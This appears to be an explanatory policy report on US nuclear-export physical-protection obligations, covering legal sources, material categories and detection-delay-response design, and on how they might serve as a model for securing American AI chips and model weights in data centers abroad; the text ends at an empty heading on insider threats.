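# Physical protection obligations for nuclear material as a model for securing AI data centers abroad

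## What is physical protection, and why compare AI data centers with it?

Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage, and nuclear sites against sabotage. It consists of barriers, locks, guards, background checks on staff, and police or soldiers who can arrive before an attacker has finished. A country that wants a significant supply of nuclear material from the United States must promise this protection at a level described in international guidance.

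A similar problem now exists in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies are placing advanced computer chips, and the AI models that run on them, in data centers abroad, where local law applies and the local government commands the police. Writers on AI policy often look to the nuclear field for precedents, and the security terms of nuclear exports are a precedent for this situation.

### Nuclear material and why a few kilograms matter

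The nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom can split when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from this chain reaction.

Natural uranium can't be used to make a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the variant that sustains a chain reaction. Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, and uranium with 20 percent or more is considered highly enriched. Weapons programs typically go to 90 percent or more, but all highly enriched uranium is potentially usable in a weapon, given enough material and expertise, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium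 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

Obtaining the material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and theft would bypass that obstacle. The quantities are small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms for plutonium, which takes up about half a liter as metal, and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) explains that these are the approximate amounts at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, with an allowance for losses in manufacture, though people often misread them as the minimum for one. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions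 about the adversary and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that even a badly made plutonium weapon that went off too early and "fizzled" could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, enough to kill tens of thousands of people in a city. It puts the world's stock of separated plutonium in 2024 at 550 metric tons, nearly 70,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

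Theft of power reactor fuel is much less of a problem. For uranium enriched below 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment, a thief would need nearly two tons of uranium to get that much, and would then have to enrich it further. Guards at a reactor fuel store therefore have quite a different job from guards at a plutonium vault, although sabotage of a reactor is also a danger, since it could release radioactive material over the surrounding area.

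### Physical protection, safeguards and export licensing

Physical protection is different from safeguards, though newcomers often confuse the two. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to verify that a state has not diverted its nuclear material to weapons. The Department of Energy (2021) lists on-site inspections, bookkeeping of material, physical measurements and checks on facility design among the methods. The possible wrongdoer under safeguards is the state itself, whereas under physical protection the state guards against thieves, terrorists, saboteurs and the employees who might help them.

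Safeguards and physical protection address different risks. An IAEA inspector might account for every gram of material at a store with one inattentive guard and a broken lock, and would have nothing to report under safeguards. Another store might have excellent walls and an armed response force, but belong to a government that is secretly removing material for a weapons program.

Legal authority also differs. The IAEA inspects under agreements that states have signed for the purpose, but it has no legal authority over how a country protects its material, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, though it helps countries that ask. Writing about an earlier edition of its recommendations, the IAEA said that responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely with the Government of that State", but it also called theft and sabotage a matter of international concern. The current edition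 is the *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/225. It is guidance for states, and is binding only when a treaty, a contract or a national law makes it so. It sets four aims for physical protection: to prevent theft, to find and recover missing material, to prevent sabotage, and to limit the release of radiation if sabotage succeeds.

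Export licensing is another separate control, which determines whether a given shipment may leave the supplier's territory. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian nuclear regulator, issues these licenses, and each export needs its own license or other authorization. The NRC must consider, among other conditions, whether physical security in the receiving country is adequate. But the license is issued before the material is exported, and the material may stay abroad for decades and needs guarding the whole time.

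For that longer period the United States relies on a cooperation agreement, a bilateral agreement that section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires before any significant nuclear export. According to Kerr and Nikitin's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, the law sets nine criteria for an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. These include IAEA safeguards on all of the country's nuclear material, a ban on any military use of what the United States supplies, American consent before the material goes to a third country, and a guarantee that the recipient will maintain physical security. The State Department negotiates the text, and Congress has 90 days of session to review it. An ordinary agreement then takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. The agreement permits nuclear trade but does not commit either country to it.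 The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries as well as Taiwan and the IAEA. The United Arab Emirates has had one since 2009. Saudi Arabia signed one in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to come into force that December. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also plan to host some of the largest American AI projects outside the United States.

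### What an AI data center holds

The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary computer processor does its calculations largely in sequence, while a GPU does a great many at once, which suits AI because AI consists of enormous numbers of simple calculations. A data center is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips with their power supply, cooling and network connections. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

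AI data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a program processes huge collections of text, images or other data and adjusts its own internal numbers until it predicts well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question typed into a chatbot. The numbers set in training are the model weights. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes them as the values that determine how strongly different inputs influence the model's output. For security purposes, the weights are in effect the model, because anyone with a copy, suitable chips and some engineering skill can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

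Some developers release "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, so there is no reason to steal them. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. But the chips must hold the weights in memory to answer a user's question. A data center in the Gulf that serves a secret American model to nearby customers therefore holds a working copy of that model, even if all the training took place in Texas.

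Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich write in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the weights of a leading model represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment in computing, data and labor, and that an adversary who stole them could easily use them. They expect China and Russia to be among those who try to steal them. They also worry about sabotage, since armed forces and essential services increasingly depend on AI systems.

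Companies still have several reasons to build data centers abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies electricity as a main constraint in the United States. A large AI data center can need gigawatts of power, and in parts of the country a grid connection takes years. Environmental reviews, shortages of construction workers and local opposition add to the delay, and some counties have stopped approving data centers. Other governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. Gulf states also have capital, which matters to AI developers that depend on private investors. Building abroad can also speed up inference, because a data center answers faster when it is close to its users. Training can happen almost anywhere, so the choice of site for it depends on power, money and politics. In May 2025, President Trump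 announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for the most advanced kind of data center.

### The comparison

In both cases a supplier sends something dangerous or valuable to a place it does not govern and must rely on the host country to guard it. American police cannot patrol a reactor site in Asia or a data center in Abu Dhabi. The company operating the site can hire guards and install cameras, but only the host government can vet staff against its intelligence files or send soldiers if an armed group breaks in. Since the 1970s, the nuclear field has worked on how to get host governments to commit to this kind of protection and how to check that they provide it.

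*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments might monitor AI hardware, lists four features that AI chips share with nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, require heavy capital investment, come in countable quantities, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The concentrated supply chain is particularly important for security terms, because a supplier with few competitors can more easily attach conditions to a sale.

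The same study notes the practical drawback that radiation detectors at a border can pick up nuclear material but not chips. Many AI chips are also easy to carry. Brookings observes that one of Nvidia's standard data center GPUs is small enough to smuggle, though some other designs are much harder to steal. Half a liter of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but a handful of missing GPUs is a commercial loss, and a rival would need thousands to gain much from them. US officials worry about diversion on a larger scale, meaning the movement of exported chips to a place, owner or user that the export authorization does not allow.

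The host government may also be a threat. Nuclear practice addresses that possibility through IAEA safeguards, so physical protection can rely on the state to guard the material. Data centers have no equivalent safeguards. Brookings points out that a host government may have lawful powers to make a company hand over data or change how it operates, and that even close allies have their own interests. Even a host acting in good faith cannot always keep its promise to protect a facility. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East.

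The main difference concerns model weights. Nuclear material is a scarce physical object, so an inventory can reveal a theft, and recovering the material ends the danger. Weights are information that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft, and recovering one copy doesn't show how many others exist. One of the four aims of physical protection, finding and recovering what is missing, is therefore nearly meaningless for weights. A thief can also steal them over a network without coming near the building. However, the files for a leading model run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason. A data center can therefore watch for very large outbound transfers.

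People have argued for years about the wider analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including proposals for an international agency modeled on the IAEA. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the comparison is still worth making, because even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. The comparison with physical protection depends less on the wider analogy than most of the proposals do. It requires only that AI's owners have something abroad worth stealing or wrecking, whether or not AI is as destructive as a bomb. The objection that AI is digital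 still applies, though far more to model weights than to chips.

Whether the nuclear obligation could serve as a model is therefore a separate question for chips and for weights. For chips, the question is whether a binding promise by the host country, with agreed standards and some way to check that they are met, could protect the hardware from theft, seizure and attack, and keep it from users whom the United States has not approved. For weights, the question is whether such a promise could prevent any copy from leaving the data center, since no one could be sure of getting it back.

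## What does a partner country promise about nuclear security, and what makes the promise binding?

A partner country promises "adequate" physical protection for nuclear material that it receives from the United States or produces with American fuel or reactors. The promise is part of its cooperation agreement, which binds both governments under international law. The Atomic Energy Act does not define "adequate". The meaning comes from the IAEA's guidance, INFCIRC/225, which both the agreements and the American export rules refer to. A separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, binds its parties whether or not they trade with the United States.

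### The guaranty in the Atomic Energy Act

Section 123 a. of the act, in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, contains the nine requirements for an agreement. The sixth is "a guaranty by the cooperating party that adequate physical security will be maintained". ("Physical security" in American statutes means the same as physical protection.)

The guaranty applies to nuclear material that the United States transfers. It also applies to "special nuclear material", the act's term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, when the partner uses it in a transferred reactor or produces it with transferred material or facilities.

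Produced material matters because a large power reactor creates roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year inside its fuel, or about 25 of the IAEA's significant quantities. A promise limited to the exported items would cover the uranium but not the plutonium. Spent fuel is at first so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it, but the radiation fades over decades, while the plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

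The words "used in" also extend the guaranty to material that the United States did not export. If a country bought an American reactor and then bought all its fuel from Russia, the guaranty would cover the uranium once it went into the reactor. The drafters of an agreement on AI chips would similarly have to decide whether to cover models that a company trains abroad on American hardware, since the weights would not be an American export.

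The security guaranty is weaker than the act's guaranty on safeguards. The safeguards guaranty lasts as long as the material stays under the partner's control, even if the agreement ends, while the security guaranty has no such wording. The act also requires a right to demand the return of exports if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, but poor security does not trigger that right. Negotiators can extend both protections to security, and in some cases they have.

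The act sets a stricter rule for the most dangerous material. The partner may store separated plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched above 20 percent only in a facility the United States has approved in advance, so American officials can object to a poorly guarded site before the material goes there.

The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements by finding that the requirement would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or endanger the common defense. An ordinary agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress, but an exempted one takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution in favor of it. Giving up the security guaranty would therefore make an agreement politically harder to bring into effect.

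The U.S. Congress adopted these terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Congress could not rewrite agreements that other governments had already signed, so another provision of the U.S. Code directs the president to "vigorously seek" equivalent terms for material already abroad under the older agreements. A partner could decline, and any attempt to add security terms to AI data center deals after the chips have arrived would face the same difficulty.

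### The export criterion and the NRC's rules

Section 127 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, also makes adequate physical security a condition of each export. It covers exported facilities as well as material, so it is broader than the guaranty in section 123. Security is adequate under section 127 if it provides protection equivalent to what the NRC's regulations require.

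Congress gave the NRC 60 days from March 10, 1978 to issue those regulations, in consultation with the secretaries of state, energy and defense. The security levels in them had to be adequate in the NRC's judgment and "no less strict" than those in any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes. The NRC may therefore require more than the international guidelines do.

Section 110.42 of the NRC's rules lists the criteria for reviewing a license application, and refers to section 110.44 for the physical security standard. Section 110.44, titled *Physical security standards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rule, requires protection in the recipient country to be "at least comparable" to the recommendations in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The NRC relies on written assurances from the recipient government to a US executive branch agency that its measures meet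 the standard, and on information from country visits, exchanges and other sources. It judges the country as a whole and keeps that judgment under review.

A country-wide judgment saves the NRC from starting again with every shipment. It also suits some of the most important questions, such as whether the country has a competent regulator and whether armed police would respond to an alarm. But it can't show that a particular reactor has enough guards on a particular night, and the written assurance comes from the government being judged.

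These rules bind the NRC and the American exporter but place no legal duty on a foreign government. If the NRC finds a country's protection inadequate, that country won't receive the export. The United States therefore has leverage over a country that wants more fuel, but much less over one that already has all the material it needs.

### How advisory guidance becomes binding

INFCIRC/225 consists mostly of recommendations about what a state or an operator "should" do. They can become binding when two governments agree to follow them or when a national regulator makes them a condition of a license. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, because the binding text adopts an outside document's content by naming it.

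Article 8 of the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), requires adequate physical protection. It also provides that each party "shall apply" measures that meet levels of protection at least equivalent to those recommended in INFCIRC/225/Revision 4. A recommendation that guards "should" report to a constantly staffed alarm station thus becomes part of a level of protection that the country must reach.

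A country must match the guidance's level of protection but need not adopt every measure in it. It could omit a recommended fence, for example, if extra guards and sensors gave equal protection. This lets governments adapt the guidance to their own sites and police, but it also leaves room for argument. The American rule requires "comparable" protection and the agreement requires "equivalent" protection, but neither includes a way to measure it.

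The technique spares negotiators from writing technical standards. It's also easier for a partner to accept, because experts from many countries drafted INFCIRC/225, and a government that follows it isn't submitting to American domestic rules. The United States can still influence the guidance. Congress directed the president, in a provision of the U.S. Code, to review whether the IAEA's recommendations are adequate to deter theft, sabotage and terrorism, and to send the results to the agency's director general.

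When the IAEA revises its guidance, American law does not change until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amends its rule. Section 110.44 mentions the "current version" but also specifies the edition, and federal rules on incorporation by reference limit the effect to the edition that the government has approved. The IAEA published Revision 5 in January 2011, but two years later the NRC's rules still required only Revision 4, from June 1999. The amendment history in the NRC's *Physical security standards* shows that the agency next changed the rule in July 2014. For three and a half years, the legal benchmark for American exports was thus an out-of-date text from before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

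The UAE agreement, by contrast, covers Revision 4, the 1999 text, and any later revisions "agreed to by the Parties". Neither government has to accept a new standard, so material already in the country can be held to an older standard than the next shipment. If a partner refused to adopt Revision 5, the NRC could deny it new licenses, but the agreement would still require only Revision 4 for its existing fuel.

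An agreement tied to one edition of the security rules goes out of date, but few governments would agree in advance to all future revisions. A delay of several years in updating the rules would be a more serious problem for AI hardware and model weights than for nuclear material, because methods of attack on them change much faster.

### Three agreements

Besides setting the level of protection, Article 8 of the UAE agreement lets the two governments review the adequacy of measures from time to time. They must consult whenever either believes that protection needs revision. Each government tells the other which of its authorities is responsible for protecting the material and which would coordinate recovery after a theft. Both must also avoid "undue interference" in each other's nuclear activities. American officials can raise concerns under the article, but it does not give them a right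 to enter a site.

The United States makes the same promise about anything it receives from the Emirates. Nearly all the trade goes the other way, so the promise places very little burden on Washington, and it lets the Emirates present the article as a mutual commitment.

The agreement also fills the two gaps in section 123. Article 8 remains in force after the agreement's 30-year term for as long as covered material or equipment stays in the country, unless the parties agree that it no longer has any relevant nuclear use. If one party materially violates Article 8, the other may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and of the plutonium made with it, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The injured party must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was not, and the problem can be fixed, the injured party must try to allow a reasonable time to fix it.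 It must also pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. Disputes go to negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accept, so neither can take the other to court without its consent.

The 1988 agreement with Japan instead requires protection at levels at least comparable to those in an annex, so there is no question of which edition of an outside document applies. The annex describes the protection for each category of material. The levels stay the same until both governments agree in writing to change the annex, which they can do without amending the agreement. Separate guidelines govern the transport of plutonium that European plants recovered from Japan's spent fuel. In 1992 an armed Japanese coast guard ship escorted a vessel carrying well over a ton of it from France. A general promise of adequate protection would have given the Japanese government very little guidance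 on how to guard such a cargo.

The administration sent the newest agreement, with Saudi Arabia, to Congress on August 24 for the ordinary 90-day review, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that follows nonproliferation. Only an agreement with no exemptions from section 123 can go through that review, so the Saudi agreement must contain the security guaranty. Saudi Arabia is also bound by the Convention, which entered into force for it on February 6, 2009, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*.

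The controversy over the Saudi agreement has been about terms other than physical protection. The administration dropped its demand that Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's inspection rights, and the agreement leaves open a path to uranium enrichment. The Arms Control Association answers 23 questions about the deal, and none of them concerns physical protection. One likely reason is that the security promise does little to limit the recipient's sovereignty. A government has its own reasons to keep terrorists away from its reactors, whereas inspections and limits on enrichment restrict the government itself. A country hosting AI data centers might accept a duty to guard the buildings just as readily, but a promise not to seize the chips or inspect the servers would be closer to the terms Saudi Arabia resisted.

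### The Convention

A bilateral agreement covers only the trade between two countries. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in 1987, is multilateral, and its original text centers on international transport. During an international shipment, a party must protect nuclear material at set levels while it is in the party's territory or on its ships or aircraft. An annex sets the levels for each category of material. A party may not authorize an export without assurances that the material will be protected at those levels in transit.

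The Convention also requires each party to make theft of nuclear material, and threats to use it to cause death or serious injury, crimes under national law. A party that finds a suspect in its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case for prosecution. Parties must also cooperate in recovering stolen material. These duties on crime and recovery apply to material in domestic use too, but the original 1980 text sets no level of protection for a reactor or storage vault inside a country, so each government decided how to guard most of its nuclear program's daily operations.

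The 2005 Amendment closes much of this gap. It requires each party to maintain a physical protection system for nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and for civilian nuclear facilities. It has the same four aims as INFCIRC/225. The Amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the Convention's parties and entered into force in May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. The United States ratified it in 2015.

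The core of the Amendment is a set of twelve fundamental principles. The state is responsible for physical protection within its borders, and for international shipments until it properly hands that responsibility to another state. It needs laws, regulations and a competent authority with the power to enforce them. License holders, such as reactor operators, are primarily responsible for carrying out the protection measures. The state bases protection on its current evaluation of the threat and applies stricter measures to more dangerous material. Protection should have several layers, so that the failure of one doesn't let an attacker through. The remaining principles concern security culture, quality assurance, contingency plans and the confidentiality of sensitive information.

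Parties must apply these principles only as far as is reasonable and practicable. The Amendment contains no figures for guards, barriers or response times at domestic sites, and it does not make INFCIRC/225 compulsory. A party with a poorly funded regulator and few guards might still argue that it complied. Bilateral agreements therefore still impose stronger obligations on the level of protection. The Amendment's advantage is that it covers all of a party's civilian nuclear material, whatever its origin. Neither text helps much in a war, because the Amendment excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict.

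More than 160 states are parties to the Convention, and more than 130 have accepted the Amendment. A state that joined only the Convention is not bound by the Amendment. Parties report their implementing laws to the IAEA, but the treaty creates no inspection body. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state may opt out of that procedure when it joins.

American law gives countries an incentive to join. Under the 1986 U.S. Code provision *Authority to suspend nuclear cooperation*, the president "may suspend" nuclear cooperation with a country that has not ratified the Convention, though suspension is not automatic. The UAE agreement creates a stronger link by obliging both parties to apply the Convention and any amendment that has entered into force for both. The 2005 Amendment therefore became part of the bilateral obligation without new negotiation.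 Under the same article, a new revision of INFCIRC/225 applies only if both parties agree to it. The difference is reasonable because each government has already consented to the treaty amendment by ratifying it.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

A buyer that disliked American conditions might turn to another supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reduces that risk because its members include Russia and China as well as the United States. The Arms Control Association puts its membership at 48 states and notes that its guidelines are not legally binding. The guidelines call for effective physical protection of the items on the group's control list. The supplier and the recipient should agree on the levels of protection, subject to the minimums an annex sets for each category, and on who is responsible for security during transport. The recipient government is responsible for carrying out the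 measures.

Members apply the guidelines through their own laws and agreements. For instance, the preamble to the UK's nuclear agreement with the Emirates records that both countries are committed to adequate physical protection and belong to the Convention. The Emirates would therefore have faced a similar expectation if it had bought from Britain instead of the United States. Without a common minimum, suppliers might compete by offering easier security terms, and stricter suppliers would lose sales. No comparable group sets security conditions for exports of AI chips.

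### A fuel shipment, step by step

If an American manufacturer sells the first load of fuel, enriched to 4 percent, for a new reactor in the United Arab Emirates, a different document creates the security obligation at each step.

| Step | Source of the obligation | Party under obligation | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for trade | Cooperation agreement, Article 8 | Both governments | Protect transferred and produced material to at least the level in INFCIRC/225/Revision 4 |
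| Assurance | Letter to the US executive branch | Emirati government | Provide protection comparable to Revision 5 |
| License review | Section 127; 10 CFR 110.42 and 110.44 | NRC | Withhold the license if protection in the country is inadequate |
| Export | NRC license | American exporter | Ship only what the license authorizes, to the recipient it specifies |
| Confirmation | Agreed Minute, an annex to the agreement | Emirati government | Confirm that the agreement covers this fuel |
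| Voyage | The Convention | Both governments | Protect the fuel in their own territory and on their own ships; the exporting state obtains assurances for the whole journey |
| Use at the reactor | Emirati law and the operating license | Reactor operator | Provide the guards, barriers and procedures that the regulator requires |
| Storage after the agreement ends | Cooperation agreement, Article 17 | Emirati government | Continue the protection required by Article 8 |

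Because this is the reactor's first fuel, the NRC sends the application to the executive branch and asks whether the export would harm the common defense and security, whether the agreement covers it, and how fully the Emirates has kept to the agreement's terms. A poor record on security could therefore affect the license. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the NRC may not issue the license until the secretary of state reports that the executive branch has judged that the export would not harm the common defense and security.

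The fuel counts as transferred under the agreement only once the Emirati authority confirms to its American counterpart that the agreement applies. The security promise in Article 8 depends on this confirmation, so it would not cover the voyage if officials confirmed only after delivery.

No document in the chain gives the United States a direct claim on the reactor operator. The operator answers to the Emirati regulator, and the Emirati government answers to Washington. If the guards are careless, American officials have to raise the matter with that government and rely on it to enforce its own rules. The arrangement works when the regulator is competent and independent enough to discipline a state-owned company. It would be a weakness in any country where the operator has more political influence than the regulator, which could also happen with state-backed data center companies.

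After a few years the reactor may also hold fuel from other suppliers. Uranium atoms carry no mark of origin, so the two governments track American obligations by accounting. Suppose a reactor supplied by another country produces 200 kilograms of plutonium, and a quarter of its fuel is American. Under the Agreed Minute, American consent rights over storage, transfer and reprocessing then apply to 50 kilograms. The Agreed Minute does not apply this proportional rule to physical protection, and doing so would make little practical difference, because guards can't protect only a quarter of a storage pool. The American obligation in effect raises the level of protection for everything in the same building.

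If protection later fails badly, the United States can demand the return of the fuel. It would then have to find special casks, a ship and a storage site for tons of radioactive material, and pay the Emirates for the fuel. Ending the supply of new fuel and technology would be much easier, and it would hurt a country that still depends on American supply. It would do less harm to a country with enough fuel in store or another supplier ready.

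## What security measures does each level of protection require?

The required level of protection depends mainly on how useful the material would be to someone trying to build a bomb. In INFCIRC/225, the IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories, and each higher category adds measures to those of the one below. Fresh fuel for a power reactor belongs to Category III, so its operator needs to control entry to the area and be able to detect and respond to intruders. A few kilograms of separated plutonium belong to Category I and need a hardened room inside three nested security areas, guards around the clock and constant surveillance of anyone inside. Sabotage has a separate scale, because the material most attractive to thieves is often not the material that would do the most harm in an explosion.

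### The three categories

Revision 5 and an annex to the Convention contain essentially the same table. The uranium figures count only the weight of the uranium-235 or uranium-233 in the material.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, unirradiated, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
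| Uranium-235, unirradiated, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, unirradiated, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | None | Any amount, unless the state decides otherwise | None |

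Smaller amounts need only what the IAEA calls prudent management practice.

The thresholds are lower for plutonium than for uranium-235 because a bomb needs less plutonium. Uranium enriched below 20 percent never reaches Category I, whatever the quantity, because it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The Category I threshold is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of that for highly enriched uranium, so the strictest protection starts before a single store holds enough for a weapon.

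At 4 percent enrichment, 250 kilograms of uranium contains 10 kilograms of uranium-235. One fuel assembly for a large reactor contains roughly 500 kilograms of uranium, so a power plant's store of fresh fuel easily reaches Category III. No amount of extra fuel at that enrichment would raise it to Category II.

Irradiating fuel in a reactor creates plutonium, which typically makes up about 1 percent of the weight of spent fuel, so 200 kilograms of spent fuel holds about 2 kilograms of plutonium, enough to put it in Category I. But irradiation also makes the fuel dangerous to handle, which lowers it one step to Category II. The reduction applies when the dose rate one meter from the fuel exceeds 1 gray per hour (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation). Anyone handling the fuel at that rate would begin to suffer serious harm in less than an hour.

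The IAEA has become less confident in this reduction. Its 2018 guide to carrying out Revision 5, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, notes that some attackers have shown they are willing to die, so radiation may not deter them. As the radiation fades, a store of old fuel may also have to move up a category even if nothing is added to it.

Dividing material among buildings does not necessarily lower its category. If two buildings in one protected area each hold 4 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the material in each building is Category II on its own. But if attackers could take all 8 kilograms in one raid, the operator should protect both buildings as Category I. The operator can avoid this by showing the regulator that a single theft from both is unlikely, for example because different employees run each building, or because each has its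 own security system and the guards could defend both at once.

The table omits some factors that affect the danger, such as dilution. A thief would need to steal and process a great deal of very dilute material to get anything useful, and a state may take that into account if it documents its reasons. Commercial value does not affect the categories. A state may protect a plant because of its economic importance, but the IAEA offers no guidance on how to do so. Negotiators drawing up a similar table for AI would have to decide whether the price of the chips justifies stricter security. They would also need to base the table on properties that both governments can measure as easily as mass and enrichment.

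### What each category requires

The IAEA's graded approach matches protection to consequences. Operators should keep Category III material in a limited access area, a designated zone with controlled entry. They need a way to detect intruders and enough guards or police to respond. At this level, Revision 5 does not call for a central alarm station or barriers to delay an attacker.

Category II material should be in a protected area inside the limited access area. The protected area should have a physical barrier, sensors to detect intruders and a way to see what set off an alarm. It should have few entrances, where guards search vehicles, people and packages. Only people whose trustworthiness the authorities or the operator have checked may enter without an escort. Each state sets its own vetting policy. Staff in a central alarm station monitor the sensors at all hours. The alarm system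 has backup power and tamper protection, and the staff have secure voice links to the guards. Guards patrol at random times so that observers cannot plan around a regular schedule.

Category I adds an inner area within the protected area, and a hardened room or enclosure within that. Barriers should stop vehicles some distance away. The operator records who enters the inner area and who has its keys, and guards search people when they arrive and when they leave. Anyone inside should be under constant surveillance, for instance through the two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with the material. The rule works only if the second person knows enough to recognize a suspicious act. If the central alarm station fails or comes under attack, a backup should be able to take over.

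The Convention's annex is shorter and less demanding than Revision 5. For storage during an international shipment, it requires controlled access for Category III material, and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, a barrier and a limited number of entrances for Category II. It requires vetting only for Category I, along with guards in close communication with a response force, whereas Revision 5 recommends vetting for Category II as well. States that have joined the Convention but have no cooperation agreement can therefore meet their treaty duty on stored shipments with less protection than the IAEA recommends.

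Material is easier to attack in transit, without a vault or perimeter fence around it. For every category, the IAEA recommends keeping journeys short, limiting the number of transfers, varying the timetable and telling as few people as possible about the shipment. Category I shipments should also travel with guards and have a control center that tracks their position. By sea they should travel on a dedicated ship, and by air they should be the only cargo. Under the Convention's annex, the sender, carrier and receiver of any shipment in Categories I to III must agree in advance when, where and how responsibility will pass between them. Category I shipments must also have escorts who keep them under constant surveillance.

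### Detection, delay and response

These measures protect material only if sensors and guards detect an attacker early enough, and barriers slow the attacker down long enough, for a response force to arrive and stop the attack. Designers compare the time the attacker still needs after the first alarm with the time the response force needs to arrive.

Suppose a vault has an alarmed fence and, behind it, three barriers that take 2, 4 and 6 minutes to defeat. The response force arrives 10 minutes after the first alarm. If the alarm sounds as the attackers cross the fence, they still need 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 minutes to reach the material, so the response force arrives with 2 minutes to spare.

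If the fence sensor misses the attackers and the first alarm comes at the last barrier, only 6 minutes remain. The response force arrives 4 minutes late and the design fails. The barriers are as strong as before, but the 6 minutes of delay from the first two did not help because nobody had detected the attackers. The IAEA guide states that delay before detection adds nothing to the system's effectiveness, except that outer barriers may deter some attackers.

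Improving the first two barriers would not help in this second case, but the operator could move guards closer, strengthen the last barrier or make detection at the fence more reliable. If the fence sensor detects nine intruders in ten and the next sensor is on the last barrier, at least one attack in ten will reach the vault before the guards do, however good the inner sensor is.

The IAEA counts an intrusion as detected only after someone has assessed what caused the alarm. Suppose the 10-minute response time includes 1 minute for an operator to check a camera. If the camera is broken and a guard takes 3 minutes to walk over and look, the response time becomes 12 minutes and the margin disappears.

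The calculation also depends on the attackers' aim, because thieves must escape with the material. If collecting it and returning to the fence takes 5 minutes, thieves who set off the alarm only at the last barrier need 11 minutes from then to escape, so guards who arrive 10 minutes after the alarm can still stop them at the fence. The IAEA calls this strategy containment. It does not help against saboteurs, who may have finished as soon as they reach their target.

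The response force needs to be able to defeat the attackers as well as arrive in time. The IAEA advises that it should be superior to them in numbers, equipment or training, so the force required depends on which attackers the designers plan for.

Designers also rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers that an attacker has to defeat in turn. A second sensor of the same type may fail for the same reason as the first, so combining different types and adding human patrols works better. Protection should be balanced across routes, because a steel door that takes 20 minutes to cut through adds little if an attacker can break through the wall beside it in three minutes.

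### The design basis threat and insiders

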